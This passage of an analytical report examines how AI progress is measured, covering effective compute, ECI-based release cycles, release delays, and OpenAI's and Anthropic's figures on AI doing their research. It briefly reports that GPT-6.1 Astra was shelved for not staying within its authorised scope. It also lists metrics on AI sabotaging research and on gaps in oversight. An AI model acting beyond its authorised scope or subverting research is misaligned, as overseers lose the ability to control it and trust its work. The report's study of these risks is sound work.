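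In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) similarly multiply 4.5-fold growth in compute by a threefold gain in training efficiency to get more than tenfold a year. They then multiply by three again for post-training gains, using an informal estimate by Anthropic, which brings the total to more than thirtyfold. That is close to the 35-fold a year that Anthropic has used as a baseline for a safety threshold. Multiplying the gains is only right if they do not overlap. If an estimate already covers finished models, as the sixfold one does, multiplying it by the post-training factor would count post-training gains twice.

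### A better model from less compute

GPT-5 is an awkward case for charts that plot capability against training compute. Each earlier whole-numbered generation of GPT had used around 100 times the training compute of the last, and Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* estimates that GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ operations of pre-training compute to continue the pattern. But Epoch AI thinks OpenAI very likely used less training compute for GPT-5 than for its immediate predecessor, GPT-4.5, though the exact amounts are uncertain. GPT-5 was still clearly the stronger model, scoring 2.65 on the scale of Ho and colleagues, compared with 2.09 for GPT-4.5.

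Changes in post-training explain this. Until about September 2024, most developers used roughly 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. The methods behind reasoning models then made extra post-training far more useful. In Epoch AI's illustration, a company that had been spending $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could get the same performance by spending $20 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training.

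At first, the new gains took hardly any compute. Tripling a $2 million post-training budget adds only 2% to the total when pre-training takes another $200 million, but Epoch AI judges that it helped at least as much as tripling pre-training would have. On a chart of capability against physical compute, such a gain appears as an almost vertical jump. These jumps cannot last as post-training budgets grow. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could scale this kind of post-training tenfold every four months. At that rate, the $2 million budget would reach $200 million in eight months, and tripling it again would be as expensive as tripling pre-training.

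OpenAI could presumably have done better still by applying the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. According to Epoch AI, it did not do so because this would have required more experiments, more high-quality training data and more time, while it was under pressure from competitors to release something. Epoch AI expected OpenAI to return to larger training runs with GPT-6, once it had learned to do post-training at that scale. The fall in training compute therefore probably reflected a temporary opportunity and does not prove that compute had stopped mattering.

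Effective compute can account for GPT-5, but only by working backwards from its score. By the formula of Ho and colleagues, a gain of 0.56 units with no extra compute requires methods that are e^(0.56 ÷ 0.168), or about 28 times, as efficient, and more than that if compute fell. If efficiency improved sixfold a year, such a gain would take nearly two years. But OpenAI had not made 28-fold progress since GPT-4.5. Its reasoning model o1, released before GPT-4.5, already scored 2.28, so much of the difference is that GPT-4.5 did not use methods OpenAI already had. Someone who knew only how much compute OpenAI had used would have wrongly ranked GPT-4.5 above GPT-5.

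GPT-5 was also part of a wider pattern. According to Epoch AI, most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. Their compute grew at most 1.6-fold a year, compared with fivefold for the models that used the most compute. Some of the latter did not clearly outperform smaller rivals. Multiplying the sixfold efficiency gain by 1.6 gives less than tenfold annual growth in effective compute, compared with thirtyfold in the table. An analyst explaining capability at the frontier should use the training compute of the state-of-the-art models.

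### Compute outside the final training run

A reasoning model can also score higher on a benchmark by spending more computation on each answer. This doesn't change its training compute, so the improvement appears in b in the formula, as though the training methods had improved.

Developers can also use more compute in training to reduce the compute needed to run a model. Tadepalli reports an estimate that ten to a hundred times more training compute can cut running compute roughly tenfold. A company that trains a small model for unusually long to make it cheap to run will look inefficient on a chart of training compute, even if its choice was sensible. For running costs, Tadepalli cites an estimate, based on the prices of openly available models, that better methods cut the price of reaching a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, by a factor of 3.2 a year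 after allowing for cheaper hardware.

There is no clear rule for what belongs in a model's training compute, either. Epoch AI gives the example of a large model that generates training data for a smaller one. If the large model's training compute is added to the small model's, the small model looks much less efficient. Ho and colleagues partly addressed this problem by excluding distilled models, which developers train to imitate a stronger model.

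Even with an agreed rule, outsiders would lack the data to apply it. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that most compute figures for the largest recent training runs are informal estimates. The 90% interval for annual growth in compute from 2022 to 2024 is 1.5-fold to 11.8-fold. Assuming a threefold efficiency gain, that uncertainty alone allows for anything from 4.5-fold to 35-fold growth in effective compute. They add that some compute estimates may rely on assumed trends, such as the rate of efficiency gains. The reasoning is then circular, because an analyst guesses a model's compute partly from its expected efficiency and then uses the guess to measure efficiency.

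### Counting the research as well

Training compute mostly measures the last step of development. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* cites media reports indicating that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs or serving customers. GPT-5's final training run was probably smaller than GPT-4.5's, but Epoch AI estimates from press projections that OpenAI's spending on research and development compute grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. With research effort on the horizontal axis, GPT-5 probably comes after GPT-4.5, as one would expect.

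Research effort has two main components, staff and the compute they use for experiments. Tadepalli relays a calculation by Ho and Whitfill that combines them by their shares of research spending. Compute makes up about two thirds of spending and grows 3.7-fold a year, while OpenAI's staff grows about 2.3-fold. With growth rates in natural logarithms,

growth of research effort = 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85 ≈ 1.15

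which is about 3.2-fold a year. Staff alone would give a lower figure.

Plotting capability against research effort can show how much a given amount of research achieves, which is Wright's law with research in place of production. Tadepalli pools four estimates of efficiency growth into a rate of 0.92 a year in natural logarithms, or about 2.5-fold, and divides it by staff growth of 0.86 in the same units. By this estimate, each doubling of cumulative research effort brings 1.07 doublings of efficiency. In his model, AI progress can keep accelerating without more compute or people only if this return is above 1 and AI also takes over research tasks fast enough.

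The return is very close to that line, and which side it falls on depends on the choice of denominator. With experiment compute included, it drops to 0.92 ÷ 1.15, or 0.8. With the 23% annual growth in research and engineering staff across the whole sector, it would be about 4.4. Neither headcount is quite the right measure, because a company's total includes people who do no research and the sector's includes many who work far from the frontier. The periods also differ, since the staff figures start in late 2022 and the inference-price estimate, which has half the weight in the pooled rate, covers April 2024 to November 2025. Tadepalli's 95% interval for the return, 0.45 to 2.52, includes values on both sides of the line.

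Adding staff and compute together also assumes that one can make up for a shortage of the other. Tadepalli cites a study by Whitfill and Wu, who got opposite results depending on how they counted compute. When they counted all research compute, compute and staff were good substitutes, with an elasticity of substitution of 2.58. When they counted experiments at the scale of frontier models, the elasticity was −0.10, indistinguishable from zero, which means that extra staff could not replace missing compute. If the second result is right, a company that doubles its research staff but not its chips has hardly increased its useful effort, and a weighted average of staff and compute will overstate how much development it did that year.

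## Counting model generations and release cycles

Unlike adding up staff and compute, counting model generations doesn't require a rule for how much of one input can substitute for another. A generation is a step from one main model to its successor, and anyone can count the steps a company has made public. But these steps vary greatly in size, and each follows a series of internal steps that outsiders rarely see.

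### What a developer can count

The smallest internal unit is an improvement that researchers merge into the core model. One improvement might save 1% of the compute in a training run, while another might be the method behind reasoning models, so counting them is a poor measure of progress. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) report in *When AI Builds AI* that some companies have begun to measure how much less compute they need to reach a fixed training loss (the model's error on its training task), which allows improvements to be compared by the compute they save.

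Developers also save checkpoints, which are copies of a model at particular moments in training. They can save as many as they like, so the number of checkpoints doesn't measure progress, but comparing two of them shows how quickly a run is improving the model. Completed training runs are a more reliable unit to count, but many are only experiments, and one run can produce several products after different post-training.

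A successor model is the version that replaces a developer's main model after post-training and testing. This definition is less precise than it sounds, because testers may see several versions of what the public counts as one model. OpenAI gave outside assessors early checkpoints of o3 and o4-mini as well as the final launch candidates, according to the system card that describes the two models' safety tests. People probing for weaknesses in image handling worked with several checkpoints of each model, and OpenAI grouped their results together.

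### What a version number measures

A version number is part of a product's name, and the developer can choose it for any reason. The table compares some steps between versions, using the scores and release dates that Epoch AI published with its September 2026 analysis of the ECI.

| Step | Days between releases | Gain in ECI points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 | 716 | 11.4 |
| GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 | 161 | 12.4 |
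| GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 | 98 | −0.4 |
| GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 | 28 | 3.7 |
| o1 to o3 | 120 | 4.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June to October 2024 versions | 124 | 4.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April to August 2026 versions | 111 | 5.9 |

GPT-5.1 scored no better than GPT-5, although it may have improved in ways the benchmarks do not cover. Anthropic's October 2024 update raised scores almost as much as the step from o1 to o3, but the model kept its old name. OpenAI, in contrast, skipped the name o2. A DeepSeek update raised scores more than either, and DeepSeek only added a date to the model's name.

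One version number can also cover very different models. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in three versions, which scored 161, 159 and 156. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Instant are 15 points apart, more than the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

### How often the lead changes

Researchers can time release cycles without relying on model names by recording how long each model holds the top ECI score. Epoch AI found that GPT-4 led for 352 days, from its release on 14 March 2023 until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus on 29 February 2024. Seventeen models led between then and June 2026, starting with Claude 3 Opus, and their median time at the top was about seven weeks. The second-longest lead was o1's, at 98 days.

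These figures count any increase as a new lead. Claude 3 Opus ended GPT-4's year at the top by scoring about a third of a point higher, while the 90% interval for GPT-4's score runs from 121 to 130. A stricter rule would make several leads last longer. Small revisions to the index can also change the order. GPT-5.5 Pro was narrowly ahead of Claude Fable 5 in the data behind Epoch AI's count, but Fable 5 was ahead in the September data.

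A change of leader also does not always mean that a new company has taken over. Of the 13 reasoning models that set records up to June 2026, OpenAI made ten, and seven of those replaced another OpenAI model at the top. Two of them, o3-pro and GPT-5 Pro, are versions of existing models that spend more computation on each answer, and each raised the record by less than half a point. The seven-week figure therefore measures how often any company's model beats the previous record by any margin, not how long one company's development cycle lasts.

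With a record-setting release as the unit of development, the identity from the start of the report shows how much of the frontier's faster pace came from larger records and how much from more frequent ones:

points per year = points per record × records per year

The first two rows of the table use Epoch AI's separate series for reasoning and non-reasoning models. The third covers the overall record before reasoning models, up to and including o1-mini. Each yearly figure is based on only the first and last models in its series, so the figures differ slightly from Epoch AI's fitted trends of 6 points a year for non-reasoning models and 14 for reasoning models.

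| Series | Points per record | Records a year | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-reasoning models, GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 5.8 |
| Reasoning models, o1-mini to Claude Fable 5 | 2.2 | 6.9 | 14.9 |
| All models, GPT-4 to o1-mini | 2.1 | 3.3 | 7.0 |

Based on the two separate series, records became about 1.7 times as large and 1.5 times as frequent, so both contributed to the faster pace. But if the third row is the baseline, the size of a record hardly changed, and the whole speed-up came from records arriving twice as often.

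That second result depends on a single release, o1-mini, which raised the record by 6.6 points in September 2024. The third row includes that jump. If the earlier period ended with Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead, the gain per record would be just under 1 point before the jump and 2.5 points afterwards. The data are too sparse to show how much of the speed-up came from larger steps and how much from shorter cycles.

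### Dating the step from o1 to o3

The length of a cycle depends on which events mark its beginning and end, even for one well-known generation. The step from o1 to o3 matters more than most because OpenAI cites it in one of its safety thresholds as an example of a generational improvement.

OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of o1, on 12 September 2024. Epoch AI dates the publication of o1 itself to 5 December 2024 and the release of the version it scored to 17 December. It dates the announcement of o3 to 20 December 2024 and the release of o3 to 16 April 2025.

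| From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview released, 12 September | o3 announced, 20 December | 14 weeks |
| o1-preview released, 12 September | o3 released, 16 April | 31 weeks |
| o1 published, 5 December | o3 announced, 20 December | 2 weeks |
| o1 version scored by Epoch AI released, 17 December | o3 released, 16 April | 17 weeks |

The two-week figure cannot be the time OpenAI took to develop o3, because OpenAI must have started work on o3 before it published o1. A company can start on its next model before launching the last, so the intervals in the table do not measure development time. Measuring it for o3 would require knowing when work on the model began.

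The 14-week figure has a different flaw because it starts with a release and ends with an announcement. The 31-week and 17-week figures both run from release to release, but they cover different amounts of progress. The gain was 11.3 points over the 31 weeks from o1-preview to o3, or 19 points a year, and 4.4 points over the 17 weeks from o1 to o3, or 13 points a year.

For comparing finished models, 17 weeks is the most consistent choice. OpenAI's own example implies a slightly longer original step of about 20 weeks. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* quotes the threshold as a step in one fifth of its 2024 time, "e.g., sped up to just 4 weeks".

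### Between completion and release

OpenAI publicly showed o3 nearly 17 weeks before releasing it, and other models have had longer delays. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 dates the end of the model's training to August 2022, about seven months before its release in March 2023. The company spent that time testing and refining the model. Such a delay therefore includes further development, and the released model may be better than the earlier version.

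Toner and colleagues found that researchers at AI companies often start working with new models before the public can. They suggest that companies disclose the gap between their best internal model and their best public one, because a company whose model speeds up its own research has a reason to keep that model private for longer.

Three cases from 2026 illustrate how differently such delays can end:

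- Anthropic announced in April that Claude Mythos Preview could find software vulnerabilities on its own. As Bogaart and colleagues recount, partner organisations were already using it to find and fix bugs ahead of its public release. In June, 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious vulnerabilities, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos. The timing suggests that the model was having effects outside Anthropic that a chart of public releases would miss.
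- OpenAI was already working with GPT-6 Astra internally by 7 August, when, as Reuters reported, it announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in the unreleased model. AFP reported that the rollout began on 3 September, so the delay was at least 27 days. Its full length is unknown without a completion date.
- GPT-6.1 Astra never reached its planned October release. Reuters, relaying The Wall Street Journal, reported in September that OpenAI had shelved it because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

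By mid-November OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, so a public chart goes straight from GPT-6 to GPT-6.2. OpenAI had built at least one other model in between, GPT-6.1, but because the chart omits it, the five-point gain that Artificial Analysis measured looks like the result of one release cycle. OpenAI has not made public how much of the work on GPT-6.1 went into GPT-6.2.

### How a varying delay bends a trend

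If every model waited equally long for release, the whole trend would shift later but keep the same slope. The slope changes only when the delay changes. A hypothetical developer completes a model every six months, each 7 points better than the last, so its true pace is 14 points a year. The table shows two possible release schedules.

| Model | ECI score | Month completed | Month released, delay shrinking | Month released, delay growing |
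|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 150 | 0 | 7 | 1 |
| B | 157 | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| C | 164 | 12 | 13 | 19 |

With the shrinking delay, the releases are three months apart and progress appears to run at 28 points a year. With the growing delay they are nine months apart, and the apparent pace is about 9 points a year. In general,

apparent pace = true pace ÷ (1 + change in delay per unit of time between completions)

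In the first schedule, the delay shrinks by three months for every six months between completions, so the true pace is divided by 0.5. In the second schedule, the true pace is divided by 1.5.

Shrinking release delays can make progress look faster for only a limited time, because a delay cannot fall below zero. GPT-4 was released about seven months after it was completed. If Astra was released only one month after completion, the two models were completed about 48 months apart but released less than 42 months apart. Their 40-point difference on the ECI would be 10 points a year between completions and 11.5 between releases. This 15% distortion is far too small to explain the change from 6 points a year to 14.

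Over a few months, a single delayed release can matter a great deal. If OpenAI had released o3 on the day it announced it, and that version had been as good as the one it released in April 2025, o1 would have led for three days instead of 98. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which ended o1's lead in March, would never have led.

### Why people count generations anyway

Much of the work around a model is repeated for each new model. OpenAI publishes its safety evaluation results with each frontier model release. Before o3 and o4-mini launched, its Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results, and METR spent 15 days testing earlier checkpoints. At 15 days per model, testing would take 60 days a year if a company released four models and 180 days if it released twelve. GPT-5.2 came out 28 days after GPT-5.1, so 15 days of testing would have taken more than half of that cycle.

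Research automation also tends to advance with each new model. At the companies Toner and colleagues describe, researchers give each new generation of models tasks that previously required people. For planning research or reviews, the arrival of the next model can therefore be more informative than the date.

A generation, however, is not a fixed amount of progress. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* makes this objection to OpenAI's threshold, which has no operational definition of a "generational improvement" and no way to establish that two releases represent equal progress. OpenAI's list of past frontier releases includes Operator and deep research, two products that apply models to web browsing and research, alongside models such as o1 and GPT-4.5. A developer could also easily avoid a rule that applied to every new generation by keeping the old name.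 DeepSeek, for whatever reason, left its version number unchanged after a gain larger than the step from o1 to o3, and such a rule would have missed that gain.

One remedy is to define a generation as the capability gap between two particular models. Epoch AI does this informally when it compares a gap of 8 ECI points to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. This unit has a definite size that no company can change by renaming a product. But it measures capability rather than the number of models a company has built. Someone could use it to measure how far the frontier moved in a year, but would still need a separate count of models to know how many reviews that progress required.

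## Measuring how much of the research AI systems do

Model counts and benchmark scores don't show whether people or AI systems did the research. At the start of 2026, Toner and colleagues described the evidence on automated AI research as almost fully dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases" from companies. During that year, OpenAI and Anthropic began to publish figures on what AI does inside their research teams. These figures are more detailed, but companies still release them voluntarily.

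### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI declared on 6 September 2026 that it had met its goal of having an automated research intern, based on measurements it had chosen itself. Its definition of an intern covers well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The announcement doesn't give a success rate a system had to reach to count as an intern, so an outsider could not repeat the judgement even with the same data.

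Much of the published evidence concerns how heavily researchers use coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run software over many steps. OpenAI adds up the time its agents spend running, counts every eight hours as a workday, and compares the total with the days its research staff work. By mid-August there were 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, up from less than one before June. The median researcher by agent use was using more than $600 of computation a day at OpenAI's customer prices, and the researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. "Researcher" means anyone in the research organisation, including managers and people who build infrastructure.

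Running time is an odd measure of how much of the research AI systems do. If a new model did the same jobs in half the time, the ratio would fall from 3.1 to about 1.6, even though the researchers would be better off. The ratio would rise if agents spent all night on a hopeless approach.

The number of experiments per active experimenter is a more direct measure of progress, because researchers use experiments to find out whether an idea works. In August it reached its highest level since OpenAI began tracking it in January 2025. The rise is correlated with the use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, but the company's compute supply also grew significantly over the period, and researchers would probably have used it to run more experiments even without Codex.

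OpenAI also had an AI classifier judge whether agents succeeded at tasks researchers gave them, excluding sessions with uncertain outcomes. Success rates generally rose from January to July at several levels of difficulty. However, over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention, and a task of a few days is several times longer. The definition of an intern allows for human direction, so this does not contradict OpenAI's claim, but a system that needs human help with half a day's work saves less of a researcher's time than "automated" suggests.

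Some of the most useful evidence is about work that people have stopped doing. OpenAI's researchers now post fewer requests for technical help in one of the main internal channels for such requests, and as far as the company knows, the requests have not moved to another channel staffed by people. One team has stopped holding office hours for troubleshooting experiments. Agents have taken on much less of the planning. OpenAI sorted its agents' output by type of research work and found that every category had grown between January and August, but high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of the total.

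OpenAI's next goal is to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The system would work under human supervision to advance both deep learning and alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as intended. This goal sets a calendar date for a development milestone. If OpenAI again decides what counts as reaching the milestone, meeting the date will be weak evidence about the speed of progress, because the company could have met it by accepting a weaker system.

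### Anthropic's automation index

Anthropic published a different kind of measure on 17 September, a prototype called the Anthropic R&D Automation Index. It uses a scale from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), which divides the work of a frontier AI company into six categories and more than sixty tasks. Epoch AI proposed rating each task from 0 to 5 by how much of it AI does. The paper's title refers to O\*NET, a database that economists use to break American jobs into tasks.

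| Level | What AI does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Adds nothing |
| 1 | Is occasionally convenient, for example for looking things up, but doesn't change how people work |
| 2 | Assists by speeding up or improving parts of the task, while a person mostly drives and reviews everything |
| 3 | Collaborates by doing large chunks under close direction, while a person makes the decisions and joins the pieces |
| 4 | Leads by completing most of the task from a high-level request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves |
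| 5 | Works autonomously from end to end, with little or no human involvement |

According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic used its own models to rate its AI research and development on these levels, which it calls AL0 to AL5, based on Slack messages and other work records. The share of work at AL4 rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic found no area of its research at AL5, and more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, so at least 64% was at AL3.

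Either a sudden change or a steady one could produce a rise from under 1% to 26% in six months. If people loosen their control over a hundred similar tasks by the same small amount each month, the share at AL4 will stay near zero while the tasks approach the boundary between close direction and supervision. Many of them will then cross it within a few months, and the index will show a sharp rise but little of the gradual change that led to it.

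AI's share of the work can also rise because the total grows. If a company has 100 units of work at AL3 and adds 35 units of new work that Claude leads, 26% of its work is at AL4, although people are as involved in the original 100 units as before. Anthropic reports that its staff use Claude for projects they would otherwise have skipped. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge thought this would have taken a person four years. Such work may be valuable, but it doesn't reduce the work people were already doing.

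The ratings are another weakness. Epoch AI describes its own as "quite subjective", and Anthropic used a model to judge the importance of models. Ratings that were equally inflated in both months would affect the 26% figure more than the direction of the trend. A change in how staff document their work could distort the trend itself, because a model can only rate what the records contain.

Some news coverage made the result sound stronger than the scale allows. Ghaffary's article was titled *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, and Yeni Şafak's *Claude now leads 26% of Anthropic AI research* described Claude as "directing" that share. At AL4, a person still makes the request and approves the result. Someone can give Claude a large task with little supervision while making every decision about what Anthropic should study.

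### Code and research tasks at Anthropic

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, released in June, put Claude's share of the code merged into the company's codebase at more than 80% in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic cautioned that lines of code measure quantity rather than quality, and that the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity.

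The two figures together show that AI's share of code is a poor measure of the labour it saves. If a typical engineer merged eight times as much code as in 2024 and Claude wrote exactly 80% of it, the other 20% would be 1.6 times the engineer's 2024 total. Engineers were probably not typing more than before, since the remainder includes automatically generated files and code that Anthropic could not trace to Claude. At a 90% share, the remainder would be 0.8 times the 2024 total. Either way, most of Claude's code was in addition to what engineers used to produce. Other companies publish similar shares. Tom's Hardware reports that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, put AI's share of new code there at 75% in April.

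One of Anthropic's tests avoids this problem by keeping the task the same. Anthropic gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic warns against treating the 52-fold result as a speed-up of real training, because it depends on how inefficient the starting code was. The test is still informative for comparing models, and much cleaner than comparing how often researchers used them.

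In that test Claude receives a goal and a way to check whether it has succeeded. Research also requires choosing what to do next. Anthropic tried to measure this ability using real sessions from early 2026. It found 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unproductive detour, showed various models the work up to that point, and asked for a next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, chose between the model's suggestion and the researcher's. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of these comparisons and Mythos Preview won 64%.

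These were moments when the researcher had gone wrong, so the comparison favored the models. On another 127 moments, when the researcher's choice had been strong, the models did better than the researcher only about 20% of the time. The rise from 51% to 64% suggests that models are getting better at this kind of judgement, but the experiment doesn't show that they are better at it than researchers.

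Anthropic also gave a group of agents an open problem in AI safety, which is how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of it in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute. They designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and the scoring, and the method did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

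Critics objected to Anthropic's conclusions. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the publication a "bait and switch", according to Tom's Hardware, because it showed faster coding under human direction rather than a system improving itself. Anthropic had also not separated AI's contribution to its recent gains from those of compute, data and human research. METR tried to do this in its autumn assessment.

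### Amdahl's law

All of these measures describe parts of the research process. Anthropic and OpenAI both acknowledge that speeding up some parts does not speed up the whole by the same amount. Anthropic cites Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that gives the exact relationship between the two speedups in a simple case.

Suppose a piece of work used to take one unit of time, and AI makes a share p of it s times as fast. The rest, 1 − p, takes as long as before, while the accelerated part now takes p ÷ s. The new total is

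time = (1 − p) + p ÷ s

and since speed is the inverse of time,

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

If AI makes 80% of the work ten times as fast, the whole takes 0.2 + 0.08 = 0.28 of the original time, an overall speed-up of 1 ÷ 0.28, or about 3.6. Even if the 80% took no time, the speed-up would be only 1 ÷ 0.2, or 5.

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | That share becomes twice as fast | Ten times as fast | Instant |
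|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 1.7 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 95% | 1.9 | 6.9 | 20 |

The tasks that AI does not help with also take up more of the day. In the example, their share of the time grows from 20% to 0.2 ÷ 0.28, or 71%. Doubling the AI's speed, so that it does its share twenty times as fast as people used to, would raise the overall speed-up only from 3.6 to 4.2. OpenAI warns that overall progress will probably lag behind its figures on agent use because it expects the least automatable tasks to take up a growing share of its researchers' effort.

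Demirer, Musolff and Yang found a gap of this kind in software development. AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%, as MIT Sloan reported in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Under Amdahl's law, a 180% increase in coding activity would raise releases by 30% if coding had made up about 36% of the work behind a release. The true explanation may be different, since some of the extra code may never have been meant for release, but using coding activity to estimate the growth in finished software would still have given a figure that was far too high.

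Human attention increasingly limits the speed of work at Anthropic. The company reported in June that reviewing code had become a bottleneck. According to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, an internal study that Anthropic published on 16 October found that agents spend around 80% of their session time waiting for human input. If that is right, a model that worked instantly would shorten a typical session by only a fifth, a speed-up of 1.25 times. People can make up for this by running several sessions at once, and by August Anthropic's interactive agents were working six times as many hours as the employees directing them.

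Running more agents creates more work for the people supervising them. Setting up, directing and supervising AI systems took up 10% of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 and 22% the following spring. According to iXBT's *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026), Anthropic estimates that reading everything Claude produces in interactive sessions could take some teams more than half the working week. Amdahl's law leaves out this added work because it treats the unassisted part as fixed. If the worked example also required new supervision equal to 10% of the original time, the total would be 0.38 of the original time and the speed-up would fall from 3.6 to 2.6.

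The law can also underestimate the speedup. It assumes a fixed list of tasks, but researchers can reorganise their work around what AI does easily, for instance by trying ten designs instead of thinking hard about which one to try. The value of p is not constant either, because a better model may take over tasks that its predecessor could not do at all, which raises the maximum speedup as well as the actual one.

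### From faster researchers to faster progress

Research needs compute as well as labour, so even an accurate measure of how much faster researchers work does not show how much faster AI is progressing. *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* defines a fivefold acceleration of research labour as AI help that is as useful to a company as having its employees work five times faster. It adds that progress would not necessarily be five times as fast, since only the labour has sped up.

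Ho and Whitfill's calculation uses spending shares of one third for labour and two thirds for compute. As a rough estimate with those shares, making labour five times as productive with the same chips multiplies total research effort by 5^0.33, or about 1.7. The gain would be smaller if compute and labour are poor substitutes, as one of Whitfill and Wu's two estimates implies. AI could also increase the gain by helping researchers get more out of each experiment.

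In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, written before METR's assessment of Anthropic, Todd judged that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough to accelerate progress greatly. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic believed AI made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Both judgements are far more modest than eightfold growth in code would suggest, though they are compatible with it.

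### How much faster people think they are

Another approach is to ask researchers how much AI helps them. They know which of their tasks matter, and they can account for the time they spend checking and correcting. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 members of its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* mentions later, informal Slack polls in October in which some employees thought the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast.

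Amdahl's law provides a check on such answers. For someone to do their old job four times as fast, the parts that AI doesn't speed up can have taken no more than a quarter of their time. For someone to do it 12 times as fast, the limit is a twelfth, or about 40 minutes of an eight-hour day for meetings, reading, thinking and reviewing that AI doesn't speed up. That may be true of some engineers on some projects, but it is hard to believe of a research organisation. METR estimated a speedup of about two times for Anthropic's progress in the same month.

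METR has also tested whether people can judge how much AI speeds them up. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), it had 16 developers work on 246 real tasks in software projects they knew well, and randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI use. Beforehand, the developers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had cut it by 20%. In fact, they took 19% longer when they could use it.

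Those results apply to the tools of early 2025 and are no longer evidence that AI slows experienced developers down. In a follow-up trial, which METR reported in February 2026, developers who had taken part in the first trial needed about 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited developers about 4% less, though both confidence intervals included zero. METR thought the true benefit was probably larger, because some developers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI, and others didn't submit the tasks they most wanted its help with. Such experiments therefore become harder to run as the tools improve. The first trial is still evidence that people can be badly wrong about their own productivity.

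Anthropic, citing METR's research, thinks the true gain in March was somewhat lower than its staff's median estimate. It cannot say how much lower, because the poll had no comparison group working without AI. It still finds it plausible that many of its staff do their core work several times faster with AI.

Flaws in surveys matter more when a company uses the results as evidence about risk. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report based its assessment of the dangers of automated research partly on a survey of how staff used the company's models. METR (2026) reviewed that part of the report in May and judged that it did not adequately support its conclusion. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk because of its sample size, the coarseness and framing of its questions, and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers to such questions.

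METR also criticised the argument itself, objecting in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially accelerate research before it could do all of it. Even if the evidence that no model can replace a researcher is sound, AI may still have greatly sped up a company's progress with people in charge. The review applies only to Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models, not to Mythos Preview.

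### What companies could measure instead

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics for tracking the automation of research and its effects. The table groups them by where the data would come from.

| Source | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Experiments | AI's performance on research tasks; the performance of people, AI and mixed teams on the same tasks; how often oversight catches deliberate sabotage; tests for misaligned behaviour; the yearly fall in compute needed for a fixed level of performance |
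| Surveys | Staff's use of AI and their estimates of its benefit; AI's part in high-stakes decisions |
| Daily operations | How researchers spend their time; defects in AI-produced work under different levels of oversight; incidents in which AI systems try to subvert research |
| Organisation | The number of researchers and the spread of their performance; how compute is divided between activities; compute's share of research spending; the actions AI may take with and without human approval |

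Many of these concern oversight because automation can increase the amount of work that needs checking while reducing the number of people who understand it. Chan and colleagues define the oversight gap as the difference between the oversight a company needs and the oversight it achieves. The most direct measure of the speed of progress on their list is the yearly fall in compute needed for a fixed level of performance. Outsiders try to estimate this efficiency gain from public models, but a company could calculate it from its own training runs. If AI were greatly accelerating the search for better methods, this figure should show large and sustained improvements, regardless of any change in lines of code.

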